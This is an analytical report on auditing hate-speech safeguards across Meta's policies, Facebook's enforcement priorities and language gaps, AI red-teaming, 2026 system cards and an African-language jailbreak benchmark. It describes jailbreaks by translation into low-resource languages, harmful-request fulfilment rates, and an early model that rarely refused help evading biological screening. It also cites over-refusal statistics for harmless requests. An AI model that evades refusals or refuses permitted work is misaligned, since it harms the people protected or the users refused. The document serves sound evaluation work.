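After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that permitted romantic roleplay with children. It had not revised the other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to release the updated version. BOOM, an Indian news site that carried the story, reported that Meta had no comment on the race example.

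This fault differs from the subset rule. In 2017, the list determined which groups were protected. The chatbot exception applied to people attacked for their protected characteristics, so even listed groups were not protected from demeaning statements. The example does not show whether the chatbot could also have written the reverse, that white people are less intelligent than black people. An auditor with access to the document should look for pairs of examples like this, because raters may copy any imbalance between them.

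OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule on hateful content that concerns "protected groups". Mowshowitz lists it beside separate rules against abuse and against contributing to violent extremist agendas. Raters need a definition of the phrase, because a rater working from memory might include old people, whom Meta leaves out unless another trait is present, and forget caste, which Meta includes. The auditor should look for a list of groups, a rule for combinations of traits, and sample exchanges that cover more than the most familiar targets.

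A group's absence from the published Model Spec is weak evidence that OpenAI has overlooked that group. OpenAI says the published version is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends but "may not include every detail". The document's stated goals include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. Groups with lawyers and press coverage can do more of this harm than groups without them, so an auditor has reason to ask which groups appear in the unpublished guidance.

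A developer's usage policy and the hazard categories of its safety benchmarks also need checking. The usage policy restricts what customers may do with a model, and the hazard categories determine which failures lower the model's test score. Either can name different groups than the specification does. If the specification covers caste but the benchmark has no prompts about it, a model could get a perfect score while writing insults about Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

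### Filling in the grid

An auditor can check the written rules by drawing up a grid with groups in the rows and types of harm in the columns. The rows should include groups the rules name, groups they leave out, and combinations of groups. Before sending the model any prompts, the auditor marks each cell "forbidden", "allowed" or "unclear", using only the text of the rules. The wording of the attack should stay the same throughout, because under Meta's rules replacing "all" with "some" can change the answer.

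The grid below shows how Meta's current public policy on hateful conduct treats attacks on all members of a group. "Allowed" means only that this policy does not prohibit the attack. Meta's separate rules on threats and bullying may still apply.

| Group | Compared to insects | Called thieves | Told to keep out | Called mentally ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
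| Trans people | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, with exceptions | Allowed |
| Immigrants | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Old people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Homeless people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Black children | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Homeless black people | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mexican immigrants | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

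In the last row, "Mexican" refers to national origin, which both tiers cover, and "immigrants" refers to immigration status, which only Tier 1 covers. Comparing people to insects is a Tier 1 attack, which is forbidden for both traits, so the cell is "forbidden". Calling people thieves is a Tier 2 attack, which is forbidden for national origin but allowed for immigration status, and the policy has no rule for choosing between them. The policy extends "some protections" to unlisted traits that appear beside a listed one, but its only example is occupation. The cell is therefore "unclear", and the other two Tier 2 cells are "unclear" for the same reason.

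Under leaked guidance, reviewers were to allow "Mexican immigrants are trash!", so the weaker protection probably prevails. The auditor should record this in a second grid, because internal instructions can conflict with the public text. For instance, the public policy forbids calling a protected group criminals, but the leaked materials allow "Japanese are all Yakuza", a reference to Japanese organised crime.

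Two people should fill in the grid separately and mark a cell "unclear" wherever they disagree. Those cells should get extra prompts in testing, because raters had to resolve the same ambiguity and the text gave them no more help. A grid for a language model also needs separate columns for different tasks, because a developer might allow a model to translate a hateful post but not to compose one. The February 2025 Model Spec made a similar distinction for some other kinds of sensitive content, allowing a model to transform text that the user supplied even where it could not write such text from scratch.

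The first prediction was that unlisted groups and combinations would get less protection. This is correct for Facebook's written rules in 2017 but only partly correct for Meta's today. The hateful conduct policy does not protect old people or homeless people, but a full set of prohibitions now protects black children. The remaining problem with combinations is mostly that it is unclear which trait prevails. The prediction also does not account for trans people, who are listed but lack one protection that Muslims have.

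The written rules for language models do not yet confirm the prediction. Meta's chatbot standards failed to protect listed groups, which is a different problem from leaving groups out, and OpenAI's phrase "protected groups" does not by itself exclude anyone.

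## Checking priorities: which harms are searched for first

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms that Facebook's software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". It removed slurs against Black people, Jews and transgender people less often. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) report these figures in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, from an internal chart that employees had posted to criticize the company. Much of the difference came from which attacks the software was good at finding. The written rules alone can't explain it, because they treated every race alike.

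### The "worst of the worst" project

Facebook already knew which attacks its users thought most harmful. In 2019 its researchers had more than 10,000 users rate 75 examples of hate speech from the platform. The Washington Post obtained the results and published them in 2021. Of the ten posts that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people.

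The researchers expected resistance from the company's leaders, who had a reputation for appeasing the right. So they travelled to Southern states to question white conservatives, whose answers were much the same. But the survey let users rate only the posts that the researchers had picked, so a group missing from the 75 examples could not appear among the worst harmed.

Facebook's automated removals differed greatly from what users reported as most harmful. According to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to takedown consisted of contempt, disgust and claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men, though the period this figure covers is unclear. In 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful was aimed at Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people or Jews.

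The first percentage is a share of takedowns and the second is a share of the worst material that users reported, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. But it is hard to see how both could be true if the software had been searching for the attacks that users minded most.

The researchers blamed several decisions. Facebook's rules did not distinguish between targets. The company had also barred its software from automatically deleting many slurs, because the software could not reliably tell abuse from friendly use within a group. This reasonably protected speakers, but it left up more abuse of the people the slurs were aimed at. The software also focused more on frequent, mild attacks, such as "men are pigs", than on rarer, more harmful ones.

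While Facebook was under-enforcing its rules against people who abused Black users, it was also wrongly deleting some Black users' own posts. People who describe racism often criticise white people, and Facebook's software often deleted posts that did so. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, told Dwoskin and colleagues that she had learned to write "wipipo" instead of "white".

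### Why counting favours mild attacks

In mid-2019, Facebook began letting software delete hate speech without human review. At that time the software detected 65% of the comments that the company determined to be hate speech, rising to 95% by December 2020. These percentages left out any hate speech the company never identified, so an attack that neither the software nor a user flagged could not lower them.

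The best way to raise a score like this is to work on common phrases. "Men are pigs" is short and varies little, so a classifier has plenty of examples to learn from. Rarer attacks offer fewer examples and are often harder to recognise. One post in the survey spelled immigrants "immagruntz". Another put the caption "Here's one of Michelle Obama" on a picture of a chimpanzee, and software that checked only the caption would have missed the attack.

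An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose users write 10,000 mild attacks with a severity of 1 each and 500 severe attacks with a severity of 20 each. The software catches 9,000 of the mild attacks and 100 of the severe ones.

- By count, it catches 9,100 of 10,500 attacks, or 87%.
- By severity, the attacks add up to 20,000 units of harm, and the software catches 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000 of them, or 55%.

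Suppose the engineers have time for one improvement. They could catch another 500 mild attacks or another 200 severe ones. Catching the mild attacks would raise the count to 91% but the severity score only to 57.5%, while catching the severe ones would raise the count to 89% and the severity score to 75%. A manager who looks at the count would choose to catch the mild attacks, even if nobody involved was prejudiced.

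The software misses 10% of the mild attacks and 80% of the severe ones. If the mild attacks are mostly about men and the severe ones mostly about Black people, it misses a larger share of the attacks on Black people, and the count doesn't show this either.

The severity score depends on somebody's judgement, but so does counting every attack equally, which treats a call to shoot migrants as no worse than "men are pigs". If a severe attack were only five times as bad as a mild one, the same software would catch 76% of the harm, so an auditor should repeat the calculation with several weights.

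### What Facebook rejected and what it changed

In December 2019 the researchers were ready to present a plan to Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, and other senior staff. The software would automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone. Human moderators would review any other post that users reported. The researchers hoped to add more groups once they had retrained the software.

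Kaplan and other leaders rejected most of this in February 2020. Three people familiar with the decision told the Post that the leaders thought the plan protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. The plan would have ended the automatic deletion of comments against Mexicans or women, for example. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that "conservative partners" might object, and that some of them might regard hate aimed at trans people as an expression of opinion.

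The leaders' first objection is a serious one. Two of the ten posts that users rated worst targeted women and Mexicans. Both were violent, so the exception for direct threats might have covered them, but not every violent comment is a direct threat. One post in the survey suggested that the only humanitarian aid needed at the border was machine-gun turrets. Reviewers could disagree about whether that is a direct threat.

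Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, defended the decision in similar terms, telling the Post that the full plan would have automatically removed fewer claims that women are inferior and fewer expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The first example fits the Post's description of the plan, but the second does not, because multiracial people were one of the five groups. Stone also pointed to new bans on white nationalist groups and blackface, and said that hate speech had fallen to 0.03% of content on the platform. That figure does not show whether the most severe attacks had also fallen.

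The company did adopt part of the project. In October 2020 engineers announced internally that the software would treat contempt for "Whites", "men" and "Americans" as "low-sensitivity" and stop deleting it automatically. The rules still forbade such comments, and users could still report them. The change reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. Facebook also assigned numerical harm scores to different types of attack, so that removing "Gay people are disgusting" took priority over removing "Men are pigs".

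Leaving mild attacks up probably helped people like Watkins, but to protect anyone from severe abuse, Facebook also had to get better at finding it. In the invented example, software that stopped removing mild attacks would still miss 400 of the 500 severe ones. People familiar with the project told the Post that Facebook's half-measures left minorities more likely to encounter racist language. Facebook did not share the findings with the civil rights auditors it had hired.

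### Who attacks a language model, and what they look for

Before releasing a language model, its developer has no user complaints to learn from and has to look for failures itself. What a red team finds depends on who is on the team and what the developer asks them to do.

In an early exercise, Anthropic told crowd workers to "make the AI behave badly", and the workers largely chose their own subjects. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released 38,961 of the attacks. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common subjects. The model's harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice.

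Open instructions therefore produced many attacks on groups. But about 50 of the roughly 300 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, so the choice of groups depended heavily on what a few dozen people thought of. The exercise was also weaker for harms that take expertise to judge, because few crowd workers could tell whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, whereas almost anyone can recognise a racist joke.

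Developers turned to specialists for such questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Specialists find problems that a crowd would miss, but they look mainly within their own field. A team of virologists, for example, is unlikely to discover that a model writes convincing propaganda against Roma people.

Microsoft's red team has written about how hard it is to combine security testing with testing for harms such as bias and offensive content. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues concluded that these harms are pervasive but difficult to measure. An attack on a security flaw usually either works or fails, whereas people can disagree about whether a reply is demeaning, and the model may give a different reply next time. In one case, the team gave an image generator prompts about a boss and a secretary without mentioning gender, then checked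 whether the pictures showed each as a man or a woman. Because a single picture of a male boss would not have shown a bias, they had to generate many images and look for a pattern, which takes longer than confirming one security flaw.

The team also recommended automation to test more widely, but insisted that people still decide what to look for and judge the results. Automated tests cannot check for attacks on a group unless someone has chosen to include that group.

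Organisations can also discourage people from looking for harms. In their interviews with Chinese red-teamers, Ren and colleagues found that subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. Red-teamers from vulnerable groups, who might have noticed these risks earlier, could be marginalised at work. The interviewee who worked from a keyword list did much the same job as Facebook's software. Such a list makes failures easy to count, but it cannot detect insults that are not on it.

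An auditor should ask for the red team's findings, its instructions, and the description used to recruit its members. If a developer had only ten biologists test the model for a month, the absence of findings about hate speech would not be reassuring. The auditor should also ask whether team members could investigate concerns outside their instructions, and whether any did.

### What the 2026 system cards test

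In a system card, a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about six pages on model safety, covering harmful requests of all kinds, protections for teenagers, unsafe actions by agents, and images. About 23 pages cover alignment, including whether the model obeys restrictions and is honest with users. Another 28 cover monitorability, or how well people and software can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. The chapter on the most dangerous capabilities follows, starting on page 71.

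| Model | Biology, cybersecurity and loss of control | Content harms, including hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About 51 pages on alignment and monitorability, plus a chapter on dangerous capabilities | About 6 pages on all content harms |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | 16 pages on biological capabilities alone; also chapter sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | A separate, later chapter on model safety and behaviour |
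| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | The first two chapters of test results, plus a long chapter on alignment | Part of a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness |
| Gemini 2.5 preview (2025) | 8 pages | 2 pages |

The order of the chapters can change quickly. OpenAI put dangerous capabilities near the end of its September card but near the front of its November one, ahead of model safety and behaviour, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The tests in Anthropic's card also begin with biology and autonomy, followed by cybersecurity, and reach harmlessness in the fourth chapter, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic used a similar order in its summary for Fable 5.1, where the harmlessness tests included bias.

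The Gemini row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a page count from July 2025 by a group that campaigns on AI risk. The count predates Gemini 4 by more than a year, so it is evidence only of Google's earlier practice. Google had also linked the card in that row to a separate 45-page paper on stealth and situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* does not restate the company's approach to content safety and refers readers to the previous model's card.

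Page counts are a crude measure of effort. An automated test with 10,000 hateful requests might fill one row of a table, while an exercise with a few biologists can take several pages to explain. Developers also have to justify their decisions about dangerous capabilities at length, because their own policies tie those decisions to particular safeguards.

The descriptions of the tests are better evidence. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to see whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) also describes an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's biology exercise for Fable 5.2 used two scenarios with 16 participants each, and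 graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model. To check for loss of control, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to see how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaved.

Outside testers concentrate on the same subjects. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows how useful they can be. SecureBio received access on 26 October and found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the model's release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research to test alignment, and the security company Gray Swan to test how the model handled malicious instructions hidden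 in other people's content. None of these assignments concerned attacks on social groups.

The tests for group harms look less thorough. OpenAI built its main set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had not responded ideally. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it shares a weakness with Facebook's user reports. The test includes a group only if people have already asked about it and someone has noticed the bad reply.

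OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, covers biology, violence and cybersecurity but has no separate category for hate speech. OpenAI does test hate speech in requests that combine text and images, where GPT-6 Astra scored slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company said the decline was not statistically significant and did not discuss which groups the failures concerned. The overall score could change only slightly even if the score for one group changed a lot.

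The safeguards around the models follow similar priorities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by their protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.2's training should also make it refuse to write racist propaganda, but Anthropic has built its most visible extra layer of protection around cybersecurity and biology.

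### The case for catastrophic risks first

Developers have good reasons to spend most of their effort on biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The first is scale. Suppose, for illustration, that a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance that somebody releases a pathogen that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 additional deaths a year, even though in most years nothing would happen. Waiting for complaints would be a poor way to manage this risk, because the first complaint could come after the deaths.

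Another reason to check for some harms first is that models may help more with harms that require rare expertise than with common abuse. People can find or write racist insults without a model's help, but very few can design a dangerous virus. This justifies more concern about a model's biology answers than about its jokes. The argument is weaker for propaganda, which a model can produce in large amounts, translate and adapt to different readers.

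The most dangerous abilities also change quickly. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Developers need new tests for new abilities, but they can reuse many of the previous model's tests for slurs if they keep adding hard cases.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applies this reasoning to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company identifies ways the model could help an attacker, estimates the additional harm, and uses those estimates to decide which scenarios to study first. It admits the estimates are "highly uncertain" because there is little history to learn from.

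Facebook's researchers tried to do something similar when they scored attacks by severity, but they compared a narrower range of harms. On a scale that includes pandemics, almost any attack on a single group will rank near the bottom. Attacks on a small group can also be too rare to stand out in a count of user complaints. A developer could therefore switch from counting complaints to ranking harms by severity, as Facebook's critics wanted, and still neglect the same people.

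The uncertainty also weakens the case for giving all the attention to catastrophic risks. Nobody knows the probability in the pandemic example, and changing it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million would cut the expected toll from 100 deaths to 0.1. The harm from hate speech is easier to observe, and in Myanmar hate speech contributed to violence. Catastrophes also harm some groups more than others, so a test for violent extremism may protect those groups even if its title does not mention them.

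Still, the two kinds of testing compete for little of the same money, because sending 100 versions of a prompt to a model costs far less than assembling teams of biologists. A developer that can afford a long exercise on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, can also afford a decent set of prompts about Roma people. Putting catastrophic risks first is a good reason to give them more staff and stronger safeguards, but it does not justify leaving a group out of the tests.

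### Tallying the effort

An auditor can check priorities by listing every safety test, red-team exercise and batch of safety training examples, and recording which harm and which group each one covers. The list should also include the number of prompts, the hours people spent, and whether those people knew anything about the group. The tally below covers an invented developer's hate speech tests.

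| Group attacked | Prompts for insults | Prompts for threats or propaganda | Hours by people who know the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 400 | 40 | 30 |
| Black people | 400 | 40 | 30 |
| Disabled people | 180 | 10 | 0 |
| Roma people | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The developer has written 1,090 prompts and could truthfully report that it tests attacks on four groups. But only 90 of the prompts, or 8%, concern threats or propaganda, and none of those 90 are about Roma people. In the earlier invented example, severe attacks made up 5% of the total and half of the harm. If a test set had copied the mix of real posts, about one prompt in twenty would have concerned severe attacks.

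The number of prompts needed to measure a failure rate does not depend on how bad each failure is, so an audit should not require half of its prompts to concern severe attacks just because those attacks cause half of the harm. The auditor should first check that every group has enough prompts for both mild and severe attacks. Severity matters more when the developer decides how to use scarce resources, such as experts' time, stronger filters and the authority to delay a release.

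OpenAI requires GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass certain alignment tests before staff can use them internally. An auditor should ask whether any result about attacks on a group could also stop a release, and how bad that result would have to be. A company might run many hate speech tests without letting the results block a release. At Facebook, researchers could not make the change themselves, even after two years of work.

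The severity weights should come from more than one source. Facebook's survey is a useful model because the company asked thousands of people and checked whether conservatives agreed. An auditor could improve on it by including members of smaller groups and letting them suggest examples, so that the outcome does not depend only on the researchers' list. The developer cannot dismiss a gap in testing as a disagreement about values if it appears under every reasonable set of weights. If it appears under only one set, the auditor should explain which judgement produces it.

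The tally should also cover training examples. A developer might thoroughly test how a model responds to threats against disabled people but include almost no such threats in the examples that teach it to refuse. Good test results would then depend on the model generalising from examples about other groups, and later training could unintentionally change those results.

The second prediction is that frequent or easily counted harms get more attention than severe, rarer ones. It holds for Facebook's software, but it is wrong about language model safety testing as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give a lot of attention to rare disasters that have not happened, and Gillespie and colleagues complained about that preference.

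It is still unclear whether the prediction holds for attacks on groups, which matter most to this audit. OpenAI relies on difficult examples from real conversations, which gives some reason to expect a bias towards attacks that users request often, although the company selects those examples for difficulty, not frequency. To settle the question, developers would have to publish how many of their tests and training examples concern severe attacks on each group.

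## Checking languages: where staff and tools are missing

In 2014 one contractor in Dublin reviewed Burmese posts for Facebook. A second Burmese speaker started in early 2015. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) took these figures from employees' messages in a private chat group. Later in 2015 the company had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, or one for every 1.8 million.

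### Myanmar

Facebook's original outsourcing site in Manila also reviewed posts from Myanmar, at first without any Burmese speakers. A person who worked there told Stecklow that when reviewers couldn't understand a post that might be hate speech, they said so and left Facebook to solve the problem. Former reviewers said the company had trained them to lean towards leaving content up.

User reports did not make up for this. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) conceded that people rarely reported bad content in Burmese, partly because of a font problem. More than 90% of phones in Myanmar used an encoding called Zawgyi to display Burmese, so they garbled Facebook's help pages, which were in Unicode, the international standard. The low number of reports was therefore a poor measure of how much abuse there was.

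By August 2018 about 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, had fled a military crackdown and ethnic violence. That month Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on Facebook attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Stecklow reports that one had been up since December 2013 and urged readers to fight them "the way Hitler did the Jews".

Facebook then hired Burmese-language reviewers quickly. It had more than 60 by June 2018, according to Su, and 99 by November, according to Warofka (2018) in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. The company also said it had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, up from 13% in late 2017. Like Facebook's worldwide detection figures, this percentage leaves out hate speech that nobody found.

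A United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook's response to hate speech in Myanmar "slow and ineffective", though it saw some recent improvement. It concluded that senior army officers should be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It did not conclude that Facebook had caused the violence, and said that an independent examination was still needed to determine how far posts had led to real attacks. The mission also regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech in the country, without which nobody could judge whether its response was adequate.

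### Ethiopia and the country tiers

At the end of 2019 Facebook sorted countries into tiers to decide how much protection each would get around elections. Platformer's *The tier list* describes the system using the Facebook Papers, internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed to American regulators and Congress. Brazil, India and the United States were in the top tier, with "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy got slightly less protection, and another 22 countries had no war rooms. In the rest of the world, Facebook would look at election material only if a moderator escalated it.

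Facebook also kept a list of countries at risk of violence. Ethiopia was in the highest-risk group in 2020, according to Platformer, yet the company had no classifiers there for hate speech or misinformation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* dates the designation to 2021, after the civil war had begun, and reports that Facebook still had no such classifiers late that year. Facebook translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo, two of the country's main languages, only after riots in 2020 killed at least 150 people.

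In October 2021 an activist with more than 120,000 followers called on Ethiopians to rid their forest of "these thorns", by which he meant Tigrayans, an ethnic group. Users shared the post over 900 times before someone reported it and Facebook removed it, but copies stayed up. A list of slurs would not have caught the metaphor. Facebook was experimenting with software that looked for suspicious patterns of behaviour and needed little knowledge of the language, but it had published few details about how well the software worked.

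Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, defended the ranking of countries, telling Platformer that it followed United Nations principles for business. These ask companies to consider the scale and severity of a harm and whether they can design an effective remedy. She also pointed out that the United Nations has only six official languages, while Facebook had native speakers moderating in more than 70. Some ranking is unavoidable, because Facebook typically needed a year after prioritizing a country to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement.

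This justifies ranking countries by risk, but it doesn't explain Ethiopia well, because the company itself had ranked Ethiopia among the most dangerous places. Ranking by country can also hide gaps between languages. India was in the top election tier, but an internal study of anti-Muslim content there found that much of it was never flagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. An auditor should therefore ask for a developer's priorities by language, since a developer that says it covers India may test only in English.

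### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Missing tools do not always lead to too little moderation. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas, and users accused Meta of silencing Palestinians. At Meta's request, the consultancy BSR reviewed what had happened and published its findings in September 2022.

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR found that Meta over-enforced its rules more in Arabic, after adjusting for the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine, and under-enforced them more in Hebrew.

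Meta made both kinds of error in both languages. It left up Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis or praised Hamas, and it wrongly removed posts from Israeli accounts and restricted some of the accounts. An Arabic speaker could therefore lose a harmless post about a protest while still seeing threats in Arabic. A single score for "Arabic moderation" would combine these two problems and could look reasonable despite them.

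BSR suggested that dialect differences caused part of the over-enforcement, because Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke another Arabic dialect. Meta also trained its classifier on those reviewers' decisions, so the classifier probably learned their mistakes. Hebrew reviewers were more likely to understand what they read, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel.

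Another error came from a worker in Meta's outsourced services rather than a classifier. While copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, the worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Anyone familiar with the region would probably have spotted the mistake immediately.

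BSR found several instances of unintentional bias, in which neutral-looking policies and practices affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It found no intentional bias. Its comparison of the two languages could not show what the correct rate of removal would have been, because nobody knew what share of posts in either language broke the rules.

In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that in November 2024 it launched a system that sends Arabic content to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta expects the change to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after it. In the same update, Meta declined to track hate speech according to the group targeted.

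### Moderators per language in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. In its report on Facebook for January to June 2025, Meta (2025) also lists how often it restored posts that its software had removed.

| Language | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram | Automated Facebook removals later reversed |
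|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Latvian | 3 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

The Spanish figure is high partly because that team also serves users outside Europe. Even so, the differences are large. Facebook had about 52,000 users in Germany for every German-language reviewer and about 370,000 users in Latvia for every Latvian-language reviewer.

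The reversal rates do not correspond to staffing levels. Estonian, with three reviewers, has a much lower rate than German, with 635. This could mean that the software works well in Estonian, Estonians seldom appeal, or three people rarely have time to reverse a decision. Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator of accuracy. The rate also can't measure under-enforcement, which was the main failure in Myanmar.

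Other platforms have wider gaps. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, which uses reports from 2023 and 2024, estimates that about 16 million EU users of X, formerly Twitter, had no moderator for their national language. Relative to the amount of content, X had 7–9% as many moderators for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as for English. YouTube, however, had proportionally more moderators for most EU languages than for English.

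Hardly any platform has enough people to read everything, even in its best-staffed languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that Twitter's 2023 staff could have covered about 25% of hate speech in German and 1% in Spanish, assuming three people review each tweet.

Newer reports have not made such comparisons easy. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the first reports to use a standard EU template, which cover the second half of 2025. All eight platforms they studied had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave figures that conflicted with what they had sent to the EU's separate database of moderation decisions.

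### Language models since 2023

Early chatbots had a similar weakness. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that people could get around GPT-4's refusals by translating a harmful request into a low-resource language (one with little training text), such as Zulu. Deng and colleagues found that models produced unsafe output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Those models are now obsolete, so an auditor needs evidence from newer ones.

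In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models in English and seven African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. They took 100 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark and had people correct machine translations of them. They then adapted the same requests to African settings, with local names and institutions. People in Nigeria also wrote 343 new requests in English, which native speakers of each language translated and adjusted.

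The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the models fulfilled. In each cell, the first number is for English and the second is the average for the seven African languages.

| Model | Translated requests | Requests adapted to African settings | New requests about African settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3%, 15% | 23%, 28% | 24%, 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1%, 3% | 7%, 11% | 9%, 13% |
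| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2%, 32% | 17%, 38% | 23%, 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2%, 4% | 11%, 8% | 20%, 12% |

The gap between English and the African languages shrank from 12 percentage points for GPT-4o to 2 for GPT-5.2 on the translated requests, but only from about 5 points to 4 on the adapted ones. A developer that tested only with translations would conclude that it had nearly closed the gap.

Most of the increase in the adapted set appears in English too. GPT-4o fulfilled 3% of the original English requests but 23% of the English versions set in Africa. Its safety training may have covered American schools and elections better than Ugandan ones. But the adapted requests are also more detailed than the originals, so differences in wording may explain some of the increase. The adapted set is an especially hard test for GPT-5.2 because the researchers discarded requests that it easily refused.

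Model size seems to matter as well. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus 4.8, fulfilled 58% of the requests translated into Yoruba, compared with 7% for Opus. Many businesses choose small models to save money, so a good result for a company's best model is weak evidence about the chatbot people actually use.

### When a model does not understand the request

The 16 models in the main comparison fulfilled 17% of harmful requests in African languages, compared with 16% in English. This small difference is only partly reassuring, because the models also refused less often, 63% of the time compared with 78% in English. The remaining replies were what Akinode and colleagues call deflections, in which the model neither refuses nor helps, often because it seems to have misunderstood. Deflections rose from 6% in English to 20% in African languages.

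A deflection counts as a success in the defence rate because the model has not fulfilled the request. In a sample graded by native speakers, models fulfilled 22% of harmful requests in Amharic and 29% in Swahili, so Amharic had the better defence rate. But the models explicitly refused only 15% of the Amharic requests, compared with 62% of the Swahili ones, so the protection in Amharic came mainly from confused responses rather than refusals.

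That protection may disappear as models improve. Grok-4.3 deflected far fewer of the new Amharic requests than Grok-3 did, but it fulfilled 18% of the requests, compared with 13% for Grok-3. Auditors can expect a similar rise wherever a developer improves a model's grasp of a language without also checking its refusals.

Software also has trouble grading the replies. The judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the majority of native speakers on 80% of replies in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The native speakers judged that GPT-5.2 had fulfilled 26% of the harmful requests in their sample, while the judge model's figure for the whole benchmark was 9%. This gap is large enough to suggest that the percentages in the table are too low, though it does not directly measure the judge's error because the two sets of requests differ.

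Over-refusal was not clearly worse in the African languages. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of a set of harmless requests in English, and between 45% and 68% in the African languages tested. The requests were written to resemble harmful ones, which helps to explain the high rates. Speakers of African languages more often got an irrelevant answer, which also wastes a user's time.

### Where the refusal fails

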